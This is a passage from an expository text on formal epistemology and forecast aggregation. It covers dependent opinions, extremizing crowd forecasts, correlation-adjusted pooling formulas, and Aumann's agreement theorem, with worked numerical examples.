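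The readers' judgments are independent only once you hold fixed both what the data support and how well the textbook treats today's pattern. If you know that the description is misleading and that the data support 0.6, each reader has a 10% chance of getting this right, whatever the other one says. If you don't know whether the description is misleading, you have to average the chances for the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is, as in the calculation above. The same applies to people who learned to think about a subject, such as AI risk, from the same few writers.

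Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that, if no opinion causes another, opinions are independent once you fix all their common causes. They recommend fixing the true answer as well, because they want to know how often a majority will be right, and the true answer is not always one of the causes. For example, jurors may learn that a defendant bought cyanide. The purchase made the murder easier to commit and makes the jurors more likely to think he is a murderer, but the murder did not cause their opinions.

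However, fixing the true answer can create dependence. In another of their examples, two agents each watch one suspect, and the suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. The agents' opinions may start out independent. But if you know that no meeting takes place, and the first agent expects one because his suspect has left home, you can infer that the other suspect stayed in and predict what the second agent thinks.

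Dietrich and Spiekermann also replace Condorcet's jury theorem with a less optimistic one. Suppose every voter has, say, a 90% chance of being right on easy problems and a 90% chance of being wrong on hard ones, where the shared evidence is misleading. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy, which was 13/16 for the textbook's readers, rather than 1 as in Condorcet's theorem.

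If easy and hard problems are not symmetric in this way, a large group can do worse than one of its members. Suppose 60% of problems are easy and 40% are hard, and each voter is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 45% of the time on the hard ones. A single voter is then right 75% of the time overall. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so it is right only about 60% of the time.

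### After a conversation

These results require that no peer's opinion influences another's, which fails when peers talk to each other. Easwaran and colleagues give an example with three peers whose credences in a claim are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, based on separate evidence and a default credence of 0.5. Their odds are 4, 1.5 and 1.5, which multiply to 9. If the first peer hears the other two's credences before those two have spoken to each other, she should move to 0.9.

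Now suppose the other two confer first. Each multiplies the odds of both reports and arrives at 2.25, a credence of about 0.69. If the first person treats these as independent opinions, she gets

$$4 \times 2.25 \times 2.25 = 20.25$$

which is a credence of about 0.95. This is what she should believe if she had heard from four separate people at 0.6. There were only two, but each of their new credences already includes the other's evidence, so she has counted everything twice.

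She can correct this by raising each of their odds to the power of one half. The product is then 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 again, and her credence is 0.9. The exponents make the two opinions count as one, which is the effective number of opinions. She could also listen to one of them and ignore the other.

The right correction would be different if only one of the pair had listened to the other. Suppose the second person has heard the third and moved to 0.69, while the third still reports 0.6. The second person's report now reflects both people's evidence, so the first person should give it full weight and ignore the third person's report. Multiplying all three odds would count the third person's evidence twice and give her about 0.93.

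She can't tell from the credences alone which correction to make. Two people who started at 0.6 and conferred would both report 0.69, but so would two people who reached 0.69 separately, and in that second case 0.95 would be correct. She has to ask them what they thought before they talked, or whom they have talked to. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula exists for peers who are only partly dependent on each other.

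### Do followers add anything?

Most philosophers would say that someone who merely repeats another person's opinion adds nothing to it. Lo Guercio (2016), in *Desacuerdo entre pares y dependencia epistémica*, describes this as common ground between those who think you should revise your view when a peer disagrees and those who think you may keep it. Elga called the idea that only independent opinions should move you further "completely uncontroversial", but Jennifer Lackey rejected it in 2013.

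In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at the papers of three equally good students. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other. If you saw Chad copy from Beth, you seem to have no reason to prefer their answer to Anna's.

Lackey replies that whether Chad's agreement adds anything depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's reasoning before accepting her answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his agreement gives you some extra reason to trust the answer, even though he got it from her. If he copied blindly and would have written down whatever she wrote, Lackey accepts that his answer adds nothing, but she thinks this is because he is irrational and therefore not Beth's peer. Lackey concludes that you can explain both cases without a principle that dependent opinions don't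 count.

Barnett answers that Chad could still be Beth's peer in accuracy, since he gives the same answers she does. He also describes a case in which everyone is rational and nobody has copied. Dawn judges a chick's sex by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chick is female, and the millions all say it is male. On your evidence, the two answers are equally likely, because all you have learned is that one of two equally good methods has failed. The millions count as one opinion, even if each of them discovered the method independently.

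Barnett concludes that what matters is whether you could have predicted the agreement, and that copying is only one way to make it predictable. A second person's opinion depends completely on a first person's if, before hearing either, you could be certain that the second would hold hers given that the first held his.

This explains why Lackey is right about the student who checks. Suppose Beth is right 5/6 of the time, and Chad never changes a correct answer but corrects a wrong one half the time. He always agrees with her when she is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises your credence in her answer from 0.83 to 0.91. If he had worked independently and were as reliable as Beth, his agreement would have raised it to 25/26, or 0.96.

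If Chad only considers whether Beth is reliable in general, his favourable verdict still gives you some evidence. But Barnett points out that it would be equally good evidence if Chad fell ill and never took the exam. If you already know that he trusts her, you learn nothing more from seeing her answer on his paper.

Barnett's test needs some adjustment, as he recognises. Suppose Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer if it shows a six, but otherwise copies her. You can't be certain what he will write, and he is right more often than not, but his answer adds no information once you know hers. A simpler method is to work out the likelihood ratio of each new opinion, given what you have already heard. With the die, Chad has a 5/6 chance of agreeing with Beth whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1.

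The same method works when one person persuades another with an argument. Suppose Chad would accept 90% of Beth's arguments for true conclusions and 30% of her arguments for false ones. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If she is so charismatic that he would accept anything she said, the ratio is 1, and their shared view deserves no more credence than hers alone.

Dependence can also make agreement more valuable. In another of Barnett's examples, Beth and Chad are each right 5/6 of the time but never make a mistake on the same question. They are both right on two thirds of the questions and disagree on the rest, so whenever they agree, they must be right. Two meteorologists could come close to this if one tends to misread fronts and the other humidity.

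Whether someone is a follower can change from one question to the next. Barnett imagines that Beth writes her credence beside each answer and is never more than 0.9 sure. When Chad sees 0.9, he copies her answer and her credence. Otherwise, he works through the problem himself and ends with a credence of 0.8 in his own answer. You therefore learn nothing from Chad if both report 0.9, but if both report 0.8, his agreement should make you more confident because he has done his own work.

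## Forecasting tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence services, began a tournament in forecasting world events. It posed 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The clear winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Lyle Ungar. They recruited thousands of forecasters and each year promoted the most accurate 1% to a group of "super-forecasters".

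People who forecast such a question have mostly read the same news, though each has probably also noticed something the others missed. Nobody could list the facts behind each forecast. The tournament's organisers had only the numbers, so they could not count each shared fact just once, as the hiring committee could with its two lists of television shows.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) show in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that identical forecasts can call for different combined forecasts, depending on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. In their example, someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin and tosses it, and it lands heads. Two forecasters who see the toss should each have a credence of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. Their combined credence should also be 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 4/5 if they saw separate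 tosses of the same coin that both landed heads.

### What extremizing gained

Researchers on the project found that the crowd's average forecast was usually more accurate if they moved it closer to 0 or 1, for example from 0.7 to 0.8. This is an example of extremizing, which means moving an average forecast further from the default credence. Most early methods took that default to be 0.5. Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2014 that extremizing could improve forecasts of international events, and several other teams found the same. These researchers mostly chose how far to move the forecast by trying different values on questions whose outcomes they already knew.

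Satopää and colleagues wanted a method they could justify in advance and apply to a single question. They tested one on forecasts by 44 super-forecasters from the tournament's second year, covering 123 questions with 17 to 34 forecasts per question. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

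| Method | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting 19%, the share of events that happened | 0.152 |
| Average of the credences | 0.132 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.128 |
| Average on the probit scale | 0.128 |
| Partial information model | 0.123 |

The probit scale replaces a credence with the point on a standard bell curve that has that much probability to its left, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. It behaves much like log-odds. The partial information model multiplies the average on this scale by a factor above 1, so the drop in score from 0.128 to 0.123 came from extremizing. This lowered the score by about 4% and made the improvement over the 19% forecast a fifth larger than with averaging alone. With 123 questions, the gain could partly be luck, and Satopää and colleagues offer the test as an illustration.

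The gain may also be small because of who the forecasters were. The average forecast of a team of super-forecasters often needs little or no extremizing, while that of ordinary participants usually needs some. Averages from forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also needed less. Satopää and colleagues' explanation is that super-forecasters are well informed and share what they find in groups, so each person's forecast already includes most of what the others know.

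### Why an average is too cautious

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a credence of 0.8 happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other credence. In 2010 Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is not calibrated and is too close to the default. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), Satopää and Ungar extended the proof to forecasts of quantities.

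In the two-thermometer example, each thermometer is right 80% of the time, so an owner who sees "warm" has a calibrated credence of 0.8 that the room is warm. When both read "warm", the owners' average credence is still 0.8, but the room is warm 94% of the time.

Satopää and Ungar trace the problem to how much forecasts vary from one occasion to the next. Someone with no information always reports the default. The more a calibrated person knows, the further her forecasts spread from it. Each thermometer owner's credences have a standard deviation of 0.30. A person who used both readings properly would have credences of 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The average of the two owners' credences has a standard deviation of only 0.25, as would be expected from a calibrated person who knew less than either owner. Taking the median has the same drawback. Both methods cancel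 random errors well when people are all trying to measure the same thing, but they can't add one person's evidence to another's.

Extremizing should therefore move the average forecast away from the default, which is not always 0.5. In Satopää and Ungar's example, it rains on 20% of days in some region and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The forecasters have found reasons to expect rain, so the average should go up, but extremizing away from 0.5 would lower it. The same problem may arise in the tournament data, where only 23 of the 123 events happened. A method that assumes a default of 0.5 will lower an average of 0.3 even on questions where 0.3 reflected evidence that the status quo would change.

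### A formula for correlated forecasters

How far to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. The simplest way to model this overlap is to assume that every pair of forecasters is correlated to the same degree.

Suppose the default is even, so that each forecaster's log-odds $\ell_i$ reflect only her own evidence. Let each $\ell_i$ be normally distributed with variance $s^2$ and with mean $m$ if the claim is true or $-m$ if it is false. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio of an observation $\ell$ is then $2m\ell/s^2$. A calibrated forecaster's log-odds must equal this value, so $s^2 = 2m$.

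Now let any two forecasters' log-odds have correlation $\rho$ once the truth of the claim is fixed. If $\rho$ is 0, their evidence is conditionally independent. With $n$ forecasters, the average $\bar\ell$ contains everything that the reports reveal about the claim, since the differences between forecasters look the same whether it is true or false. This average still has a mean of $m$ or $-m$, but its variance is

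$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Using this variance in the expression for the likelihood ratio, and replacing $2m$ with $s^2$, gives

$$\text{combined log-odds} = \frac{n\,\bar\ell}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\cdots+\ell_n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For two people, you add their log-odds and divide by $1+\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0, this is the product-of-odds rule. As $\rho$ approaches 1, it becomes the average of the log-odds. Ann's 0.7 and Ben's 0.8 combine to 0.90 if $\rho$ is 0, to 0.82 if it is 0.5, and to 0.75 if it is 1. With an even default, both of them should finish above 0.8 as long as $\rho$ is below about 0.61. (At exactly 1 the model allows no disagreement, so the last figure is only a limit.)

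If the default isn't even, you subtract its log-odds $d$ from each report before combining them, and add it back once at the end:

$$\text{combined log-odds} = d + \frac{(\ell_1-d)+\cdots+(\ell_n-d)}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For two rain forecasts of 0.3 with a default of 0.2 and a $\rho$ of 0.5, this gives 0.34. The version for a default of 0.5 would give 0.24. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) derives weights of the same form for a family of scales that includes the probit. In its model, $\rho$ is the correlation between the forecasters' information without conditioning on whether the claim is true. The default always gets a negative weight because every forecaster has already included it in her forecast.

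### How many opinions a crowd is worth

The formula multiplies the average log-odds by $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which would equal $n$ if the forecasters were independent. This factor is therefore the effective number of forecasters, meaning how many independent forecasters would provide as much information as the crowd.

| Correlation | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | No limit on numbers |
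|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit in the last column can be found by dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $n$, which gives $1/(1/n + \rho - \rho/n)$. As $n$ grows, the terms divided by $n$ approach zero, leaving $1/\rho$. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler drew attention to this limit in 1985. If forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, even a million of them provide no more information than two independent ones.

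Suppose ten forecasters all report 0.6, with a default of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3. Their combined credence should be 0.75. If ninety more people join them with the same report, it rises only to 0.79, and it would stay below 0.80 however many more joined. With a correlation of 0.1, the original ten would have reached 0.89. An organiser with money to spend would therefore do better to look for a few people with unusual sources than to enlarge the crowd.

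The same arithmetic lets you check whether an extremizing factor is reasonable. Someone who doubles a large crowd's average log-odds is assuming a correlation of about 0.5 between its members, or about 0.33 if she triples it.

A single correlation for everyone is a crude summary, because real crowds contain clusters, such as people who follow the same analyst. Errors also don't always follow bell curves. There is still a ceiling in the case of the meteorologists who learned from one textbook, although nothing in it resembles a bell curve. Each had odds of 3:1 that the data supported the higher figure, and a thousand who agreed had odds of 13:3, which makes them equivalent to about 1.3 independent meteorologists on the log-odds scale.

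### The partial information model

The correlation formula describes overlap in terms of forecasters' errors, while Satopää and colleagues model the information itself. They imagine a large pool of small pieces of information, each of which counts for or against the event by a random amount. The event happens if the whole pool adds up to more than zero, so its probability before anyone sees any information is 0.5. Each forecaster sees only the total of her own part of the pool.

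Scale the pool so that its total has a variance of 1. Suppose a forecaster sees a share $\delta$ of it, which adds up to $x$. The part she hasn't seen has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1-\delta$. Her credence that the whole pool is positive is therefore

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below the number in brackets. If she sees 30% of the pool and reports 0.7, her part must add up to about 0.44.

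Now suppose a second forecaster has also seen 30% of the pool and reports 0.7. If they share nothing, they have together seen 60% of it, adding up to 0.88. The remaining 40% has a standard deviation of 0.63, and 0.88/0.63 is about 1.39, which corresponds to a credence of 0.917. If they have seen exactly the same 30%, the second report adds nothing and the answer stays at 0.7. For cases in between, let $\lambda$ be the proportion of each forecaster's information that the other also has. The combined credence is then

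$$\Phi\left(\frac{(x_1+x_2)/(1+\lambda)}{\sqrt{1-2\delta/(1+\lambda)}}\right)$$

| Share of each forecaster's information that the other also has | Combined credence from two reports of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.917 |
| A quarter | 0.835 |
| Half | 0.775 |
| Three quarters | 0.732 |
| All | 0.700 |

The first figure is higher than the 0.845 given by the product-of-odds rule because the two assume different kinds of independence. The product rule is for evidence that is independent only once the truth is fixed, like the readings of two thermometers, which tend to agree because they respond to the same room. Two forecasters who see different parts of the pool have no such tendency, since their totals are independent before the outcome is known. Their agreement is therefore more surprising and is stronger evidence. The model matches the product rule when the forecasters share just over a fifth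 of their information.

The combined credence also depends on how much each person has seen. If two forecasters have each seen a separate 10% of the pool, two reports of 0.7 combine to 0.87. If each has seen a separate half, the same two reports imply that the whole pool adds up to more than zero, so the event is certain.

This complicates the explanation for super-forecasters. For a fixed overlap, better-informed people need more extremizing. But people who know nearly everything must share most of what they know, which reduces the need. Two forecasters who have each seen 80% of the pool must have at least three quarters of their information in common. If they have 90% in common, two reports of 0.7 combine to only 0.73.

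Satopää and colleagues use the forecasts on a single question to estimate how much the forecasters know and how much of that information they share. Well-informed people tend to give forecasts far from 0.5, and people who share a lot of information tend to give similar ones, so twenty forecasts close to 0.9 suggest a lot of knowledge and a lot of overlap. But forecasts can also be far from 0.5 because the forecasters are overconfident. The model assumes that everyone is calibrated, so overconfidence would inflate its estimate of how much they know.

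Extremizing is not guaranteed to help on any particular question. Unless the forecasters all have the same information, someone who had all of it would provably hold a more extreme credence than the average on the probit scale *more often than not*. In the remaining cases, the average is already too extreme or is on the wrong side of 0.5.

### When a worse forecaster gets a negative weight

In the cases so far, the combined forecast has fallen outside the range of the two reports because the two people had separate evidence pointing the same way. This can also happen when their evidence overlaps heavily and one of them is less accurate than the other.

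Suppose two analysts predict the price of a barrel of oil. Neither is biased. The better one's errors have a standard deviation of \$1 and the worse one's have a standard deviation of \$2, with a correlation of 0.8. Perhaps the second analyst reads everything the first one reads and overreacts to it. If you want the weighted average with the smallest typical error, and the weights have to add up to 1, the better analyst's weight is

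$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2} = \frac{4-1.6}{1+4-3.2} = \frac43$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. The worse analyst therefore gets a weight of −1/3. If the better one says \$70 and the worse one says \$73, the combined forecast is \$69.

When something misleads the better analyst by \$1, it tends to mislead the worse one by \$1.60 in the same direction. If the worse analyst's forecast is higher, then most likely both forecasts are too high and his is further off. On average, the better analyst's error is a third of the gap between them. The gap here is \$3, so her forecast should come down by \$1.

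The combined forecast has a typical error of \$0.89, compared with \$1 for the better analyst alone. A simple average of the two analysts' forecasts has a typical error of \$1.43, so ignoring the worse analyst is better than averaging. The worse analyst gets a negative weight in the combined forecast when the correlation is higher than the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 0.5 here, and a weight of zero when the correlation is exactly 0.5.

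This method is risky with real people. If the true correlation were 0.4 and you used weights of 4/3 and −1/3, your typical error would be \$1.23, which is larger than if you listened only to the better analyst. Estimating a correlation that precisely takes a long record of both people's forecasts on similar questions. Without that record, it seems safer to give the weaker forecaster no weight than a negative weight.

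### When to pull a forecast inward

Lichtendahl and colleagues ask whether it is ever right to move an average forecast towards the default, the opposite of extremizing. They divide what forecasters know into three parts: the default that everybody knows, each forecaster's private information, and information that all the forecasters share but the person combining their forecasts lacks. Private information is the reason for extremizing, but information shared among the forecasters weakens that reason and sometimes makes it better to move the average towards the default.

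In one of their examples, a decision maker wants the probability that a borrower will default on a loan. Everyone starts from the flat prior used for the urn, and each of two experts has seen the records of two earlier borrowers. One expert reports 3/4, so both of her borrowers must have defaulted. The other reports 1/2, so one of his did. The average of the two reports is 0.625. If the experts saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the decision maker's credence should be 4/6, or about 0.67. But if one borrower appears in both records, that borrower must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's borrowers did. Then two of three borrowers defaulted, and the right credence is 3/5, which is closer to the starting credence of 1/2 than the average is.

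Averaging credences instead of log-odds can also put a forecast on the wrong side of the default. Suppose an event has a default of 0.2, and two people with conditionally independent evidence report 0.4 and 0.05. Their average is 0.225, slightly above the default, and extremizing it away from the default would raise it further. A fall from 0.2 to 0.05 takes much stronger evidence than a rise to 0.4, so dividing out the default gives a combined credence of 0.12. Lichtendahl and colleagues find a similar effect in their probit model, which sometimes pulls the average inward even when the experts share no information.

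Overconfidence is another reason to move the combined forecast toward 50%, and probably a common one outside groups of selected forecasters. Suppose past results show that you should halve each forecaster's log-odds to make her calibrated. You then have to halve the combined log-odds too. For a large crowd with a correlation of 0.6, the formula multiplies the average log-odds by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and halving this gives 0.83. The crowd's average is therefore too extreme, even though its members have some separate evidence. In a large crowd this happens whenever the factor that corrects for overconfidence is smaller than the correlation.

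Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method by predicting which of about a million home loans would default and which of 73,000 used cars were defective. They report that it was more accurate than the existing methods. The forecasters were three machine-learning models, and the base rates were far from 50%, at 8.5% for the loans and 12.3% for the cars. Earlier extremizing methods either assumed a base rate of 50% or left it out, so these data suited a method that includes it. The tests don't show how much the method would improve the forecasts of a crowd of people.

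### Guarantees when the overlap is unknown

Often you have no past results from which to estimate a correlation. Neyman and Roughgarden ask what you can still guarantee when combining forecasts of a quantity. If you know nothing about how the forecasters' information is related, you can't guarantee anything. Suppose two people each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the quantity is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. Each person will always forecast 0.5. The two results together determine the quantity, but no method that uses only the forecasts can recover it.

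Guarantees become possible if you rule out cases where information is worth more in combination than separately. With two forecasters and a known default, the best guarantee was 76% of the improvement that someone with all their information could make. You reach it by extremizing, which here means moving the average forecast to 1.29 times its original distance from the default. The best factor rises with the number of forecasters, to 1.42 for three and 1.58 for seven, but never exceeds $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73). These factors fit the amounts of extremizing that Satopää and Ungar found useful in practice.

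Neyman and Roughgarden introduce their problem with three forecasts of US economic growth: 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The historical average is 3%, and the mean forecast is about 1.3%. Multiplying the mean's distance from the historical average by 1.42 gives an extremized forecast of about 0.6%.

It may seem strange that the factor levels off, since a hundred independent forecasters would justify a huge one. The reason is that a method that works in the worst case also has to allow for a hundred copies of the same forecaster. Suppose you know that $n$ forecasters are either all copies or all independent, and that in the independent case the quantity is the sum of what they have separately seen. For copies the right factor is 1, and for independent forecasters it is $n$. A factor of $d$ loses a share $(d-1)^2$ of the possible improvement if they are copies and $(n-d)^2/n^2$ if they are independent.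 These losses are equal when

$$d = \frac{2n}{n+1}$$

which stays below 2 however large $n$ is. The guarantee itself gets weaker as the crowd grows. For seven forecasters, the best factor secures only 31% of the possible improvement, and averaging secures 25%. These figures describe the least favourable arrangement of information that the assumptions allow. A tournament organiser with several hundred past questions can estimate the right factor from them, and has little reason to plan for the worst case.

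### Mulligan's criticism of the product rule

Mulligan thinks that dependence between people is so common that the product-of-odds rule is useless in practice. In his example of the three gamblers, two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race. If both report 0.8, the rule raises their credence to 0.94. It would do the same if one of them had used the mathematical system instead, but the increase is plausible only in that case.

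Easwaran and colleagues had suggested dealing with dependence by raising each person's odds to a power, so that two perfectly correlated peers would each get an exponent of one half. Mulligan rejects this too. In his example, a person with a credence of 0.4 meets a more competent person with a credence of 0.7, whose odds get an exponent of 2, and the first person's credence rises to 0.78. Mulligan argues that someone who doubted the claim can't reasonably end up more confident in it than the expert who convinced her.

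Mulligan's objection to the bare product rule is right, and the tournaments support it. If a few thousand forecasters had multiplied their odds, nearly every answer would have been almost 0 or 1. But his case against exponents doesn't work. Dependence requires exponents *below* 1, and with those a person at 0.4 can never go past 0.7. The correlation formula is a version of the product rule in which everyone's exponent is $1/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. For the two gamblers who use the same method, the exponents are one half and the result stays at 0.8, as Mulligan wants.

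Going past the expert's credence can also be right. If the default was 0.2, the person at 0.4 had already found evidence for the claim. Combining her evidence with the expert's would give 0.86 if the two were conditionally independent.

Mulligan recommends Genest and Schervish's formula instead, which in its full form covers any number of people:

$$\text{new credence} = c + \lambda_2(q_2-\mu_2) + \lambda_3(q_3-\mu_3) + \cdots$$

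The symbols mean the same as for a single peer, except that $\lambda_i$ now measures how much person $i$ adds to what you and the others already provide. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the overlap in the partial information model.) The formula accounts for dependence through the $\lambda$s. If you use your own method and two other gamblers share a different one, you give the first a positive $\lambda$ and the second a $\lambda$ of 0, since you could have predicted the second report from the first.

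The numbers must satisfy certain inequalities, or a very high or low report could push your credence above 1 or below 0. The first gambler has a credence of 0.8 and expects a report of about 0.4 from the one with the mathematical system. This limits the $\lambda$ she can give him to about 1/3, so Mulligan's choice of 0.3 is close to the maximum. If she thought he had much more insight than this, she couldn't consistently be so confident while expecting him to disagree. Mulligan also mentions that $\lambda$ can be negative, as for the analyst who overreacts.

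The formula doesn't specify how to choose $\lambda$ for people who are partly dependent. The $\lambda$s are by definition regression coefficients, the weights that would best predict the truth from everyone's reports. If $n$ people are equally informative and every pair of their reports has correlation $r$, each coefficient is the one you would use for a single person divided by $1+(n-1)r$. This has the same form as the correlation formula, but here $r$ is the correlation between reports without conditioning on whether the claim is true.

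Suppose your credence is 0.5, you expect each of two people to report 0.5, and you would give either of them a $\lambda$ of 0.4 if you heard from only one. A single report of 0.8 raises your credence to 0.62. If their reports have a correlation of 0.5, each $\lambda$ falls to 0.27, and two reports of 0.8 raise your credence to 0.66.

The formula that Mulligan recommends still requires an estimate of how dependent people's opinions are on each other. A tournament organiser can estimate this from past results, but someone who meets two strangers with opinions about a horse race mostly has to guess. Even so, she may do better by guessing the correlation than by setting it to zero, as in the product rule.

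## Two people announcing their probabilities in turn

So far each person has reported a credence only once. But if Ann hears Ben's credence, revises her own and announces the result, Ben can learn from how far she moved, revise his own credence and reply. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people who keep doing this will reach the same credence after a finite number of announcements. They assumed that each person could have received only finitely many different signals, and that both started from a common prior, meaning that they had the same credence in every possibility before getting any private signals.

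### Nine cards

In the best-known example, which Liang (2022) teaches in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, someone draws one of nine cards numbered 1 to 9, each equally likely. Ann learns only whether the card is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. Economists call such a division of the possible states an information partition, and Ann and Ben know each other's partitions. The claim they are assessing is that the card is a 3 or a 4. The card is actually the 1.

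Ann knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so her credence is 1/3. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2. They take turns, and Ann goes first.

| Announcement | What the speaker would say for each group still possible | Cards ruled out | Cards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 1/3 for 1–3, 1/3 for 4–6, 0 for 7–9 | 7, 8, 9 | 1–6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 1/2 for 1–4, 0 for 5–6 | 5, 6 | 1–4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 1/3 for 1–3, 1 for 4 | 4 | 1–3 |
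| Ben: 1/3 | 1/3 for 1–3 | none | 1–3 |

The first two announcements rule out only cards the listener had already excluded. Ben knew the card was not 7, 8 or 9, and Ann knew it was not 5 or 6. But if Ann had been told "4–6", Ben's 1/2 would have left her with only the 4, and she would have changed her credence to 1. When she instead repeats 1/3, Ben can tell the card isn't the 4, so he lowers his credence.

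They end at 1/3, which is also what they would believe if they had told each other their groups. The shortcuts from earlier cases don't reliably give this answer. Averaging 1/3 and 1/2 gives about 0.42. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds for the default credence of 2/9 gives about 0.64, because that rule assumes the signals are conditionally independent, and these aren't.

### Aumann's theorem

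Ann and Ben made progress even though they told each other things they already knew. Aaronson's *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* illustrates how this can happen with a puzzle about two children with muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not her own. A teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves. Neither does. When the teacher asks again, both know, because each realises that the other would have said yes the first time if she had seen a clean forehead.

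The teacher's announcement made the fact common knowledge. Both children know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. Before the announcement, each child thought her own forehead might be clean, in which case the other child would have seen no mud.

Liang suggests finding what is common knowledge in the card example by imagining an ant that starts on the true card. The ant can walk to any card in the same group as its current card in either Ann's or Ben's partition, and it can keep switching between partitions. Something is common knowledge if it holds for every card the ant can reach. At the start, the ant can get from 1 to 4 through Ben's group, then to 6 through Ann's, to 8 through Ben's and to 9 through Ann's. So all that is common knowledge about the card is that it is one of the nine. Each announcement removes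 cards, and in the end the ant can't get beyond 3.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have a common prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal. The proof is short. Let $K$ be the set of states that the ant can reach. It consists of whole groups from Ann's partition, $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, and also of whole groups from Ben's. If it is common knowledge that Ann's credence in the claim $A$ is $q_1$, she must have that credence in every one of her groups within $K$:

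$$P(A \cap C_j) = q_1\,P(C_j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

Adding these equations gives $P(A \cap K) = q_1 P(K)$, so $q_1$ is the prior probability of the claim given $K$. The same reasoning applied to Ben's groups shows that his credence $q_2$ is also this probability, so $q_1 = q_2$.

Aumann wrote that he published the result with some diffidence because the mathematics was trivial. But in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall that when they first saw the paper as students, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result.

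The theorem would be false if it required only that each person know the other's credence. Take four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim that the card drawn is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether it is in 1–2 or 3–4, and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 2, Ann's credence is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's credence before either speaks. But Ben thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. When Ben announces 1/3, he publicly rules out the 4. Ann then announces 1/2, which rules out the 3, and Ben moves to 1/2 as well.

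### Learning how much the other has seen

Further rounds can also reveal the weight of evidence behind a credence, which a single report does not show. Aumann describes two people with a flat prior over a coin's chance of heads, who have each privately tossed it a few times. One got three heads and a tail, the other one head and three tails. Their credences that the next toss will land heads are 2/3 and 1/3. Neither knows how many tosses the other made, so each may be inclined to give more weight to her own tosses. Aumann points out that they must still reach the same credence if they keep exchanging credences.

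For example, suppose each person was equally likely to get one toss or four, and both know this. A credence of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or from three heads in four. After they announce 2/3 and 1/3 at the same time, each person's new credence depends on how many tosses they made themselves. The first person made four, so she moves to 0.55. With one toss, she would have moved to 0.48. The second person also made four and moves to 0.45, but would have moved to 0.52 with one. When they announce these new credences, each can tell that the other made four tosses. Together they have seen four heads and four tails, so both move to 1/2.

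### How long a disagreement can last

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, for any number $n$, two people can repeat the same conflicting credences for $n-1$ steps and then agree at step $n$. In *Rational Dialogues* they prove that any finite exchange of credences could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The only exception is an exchange in which one person announces a credence of 0 or 1 and the other doesn't immediately agree.

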